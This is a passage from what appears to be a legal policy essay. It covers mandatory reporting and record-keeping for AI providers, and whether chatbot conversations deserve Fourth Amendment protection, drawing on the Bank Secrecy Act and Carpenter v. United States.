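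Requiring companies to report only what they find can give them a reason not to look, since a provider that stores no records and links no accounts will have less to report than one that monitors carefully. Legislators could prevent this by requiring providers to keep records, as the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 does for banks. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because the government needed legal process to obtain the records and because the reporting rules covered particular kinds of transactions.

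AI conversations may deserve stronger protection than bank statements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that people keep a privacy interest in the location records their phone company collects. It considered how revealing and comprehensive the records were and whether people could avoid creating them. De Mello Barreto argues that conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than location records because they expose thoughts directly. People still choose to type each question, which weakens the case for protection, but they may have less choice as AI becomes part of ordinary work software. A law that made providers store everyone's conversations would therefore be easier to challenge than one limited to specific signs of catastrophic misuse.
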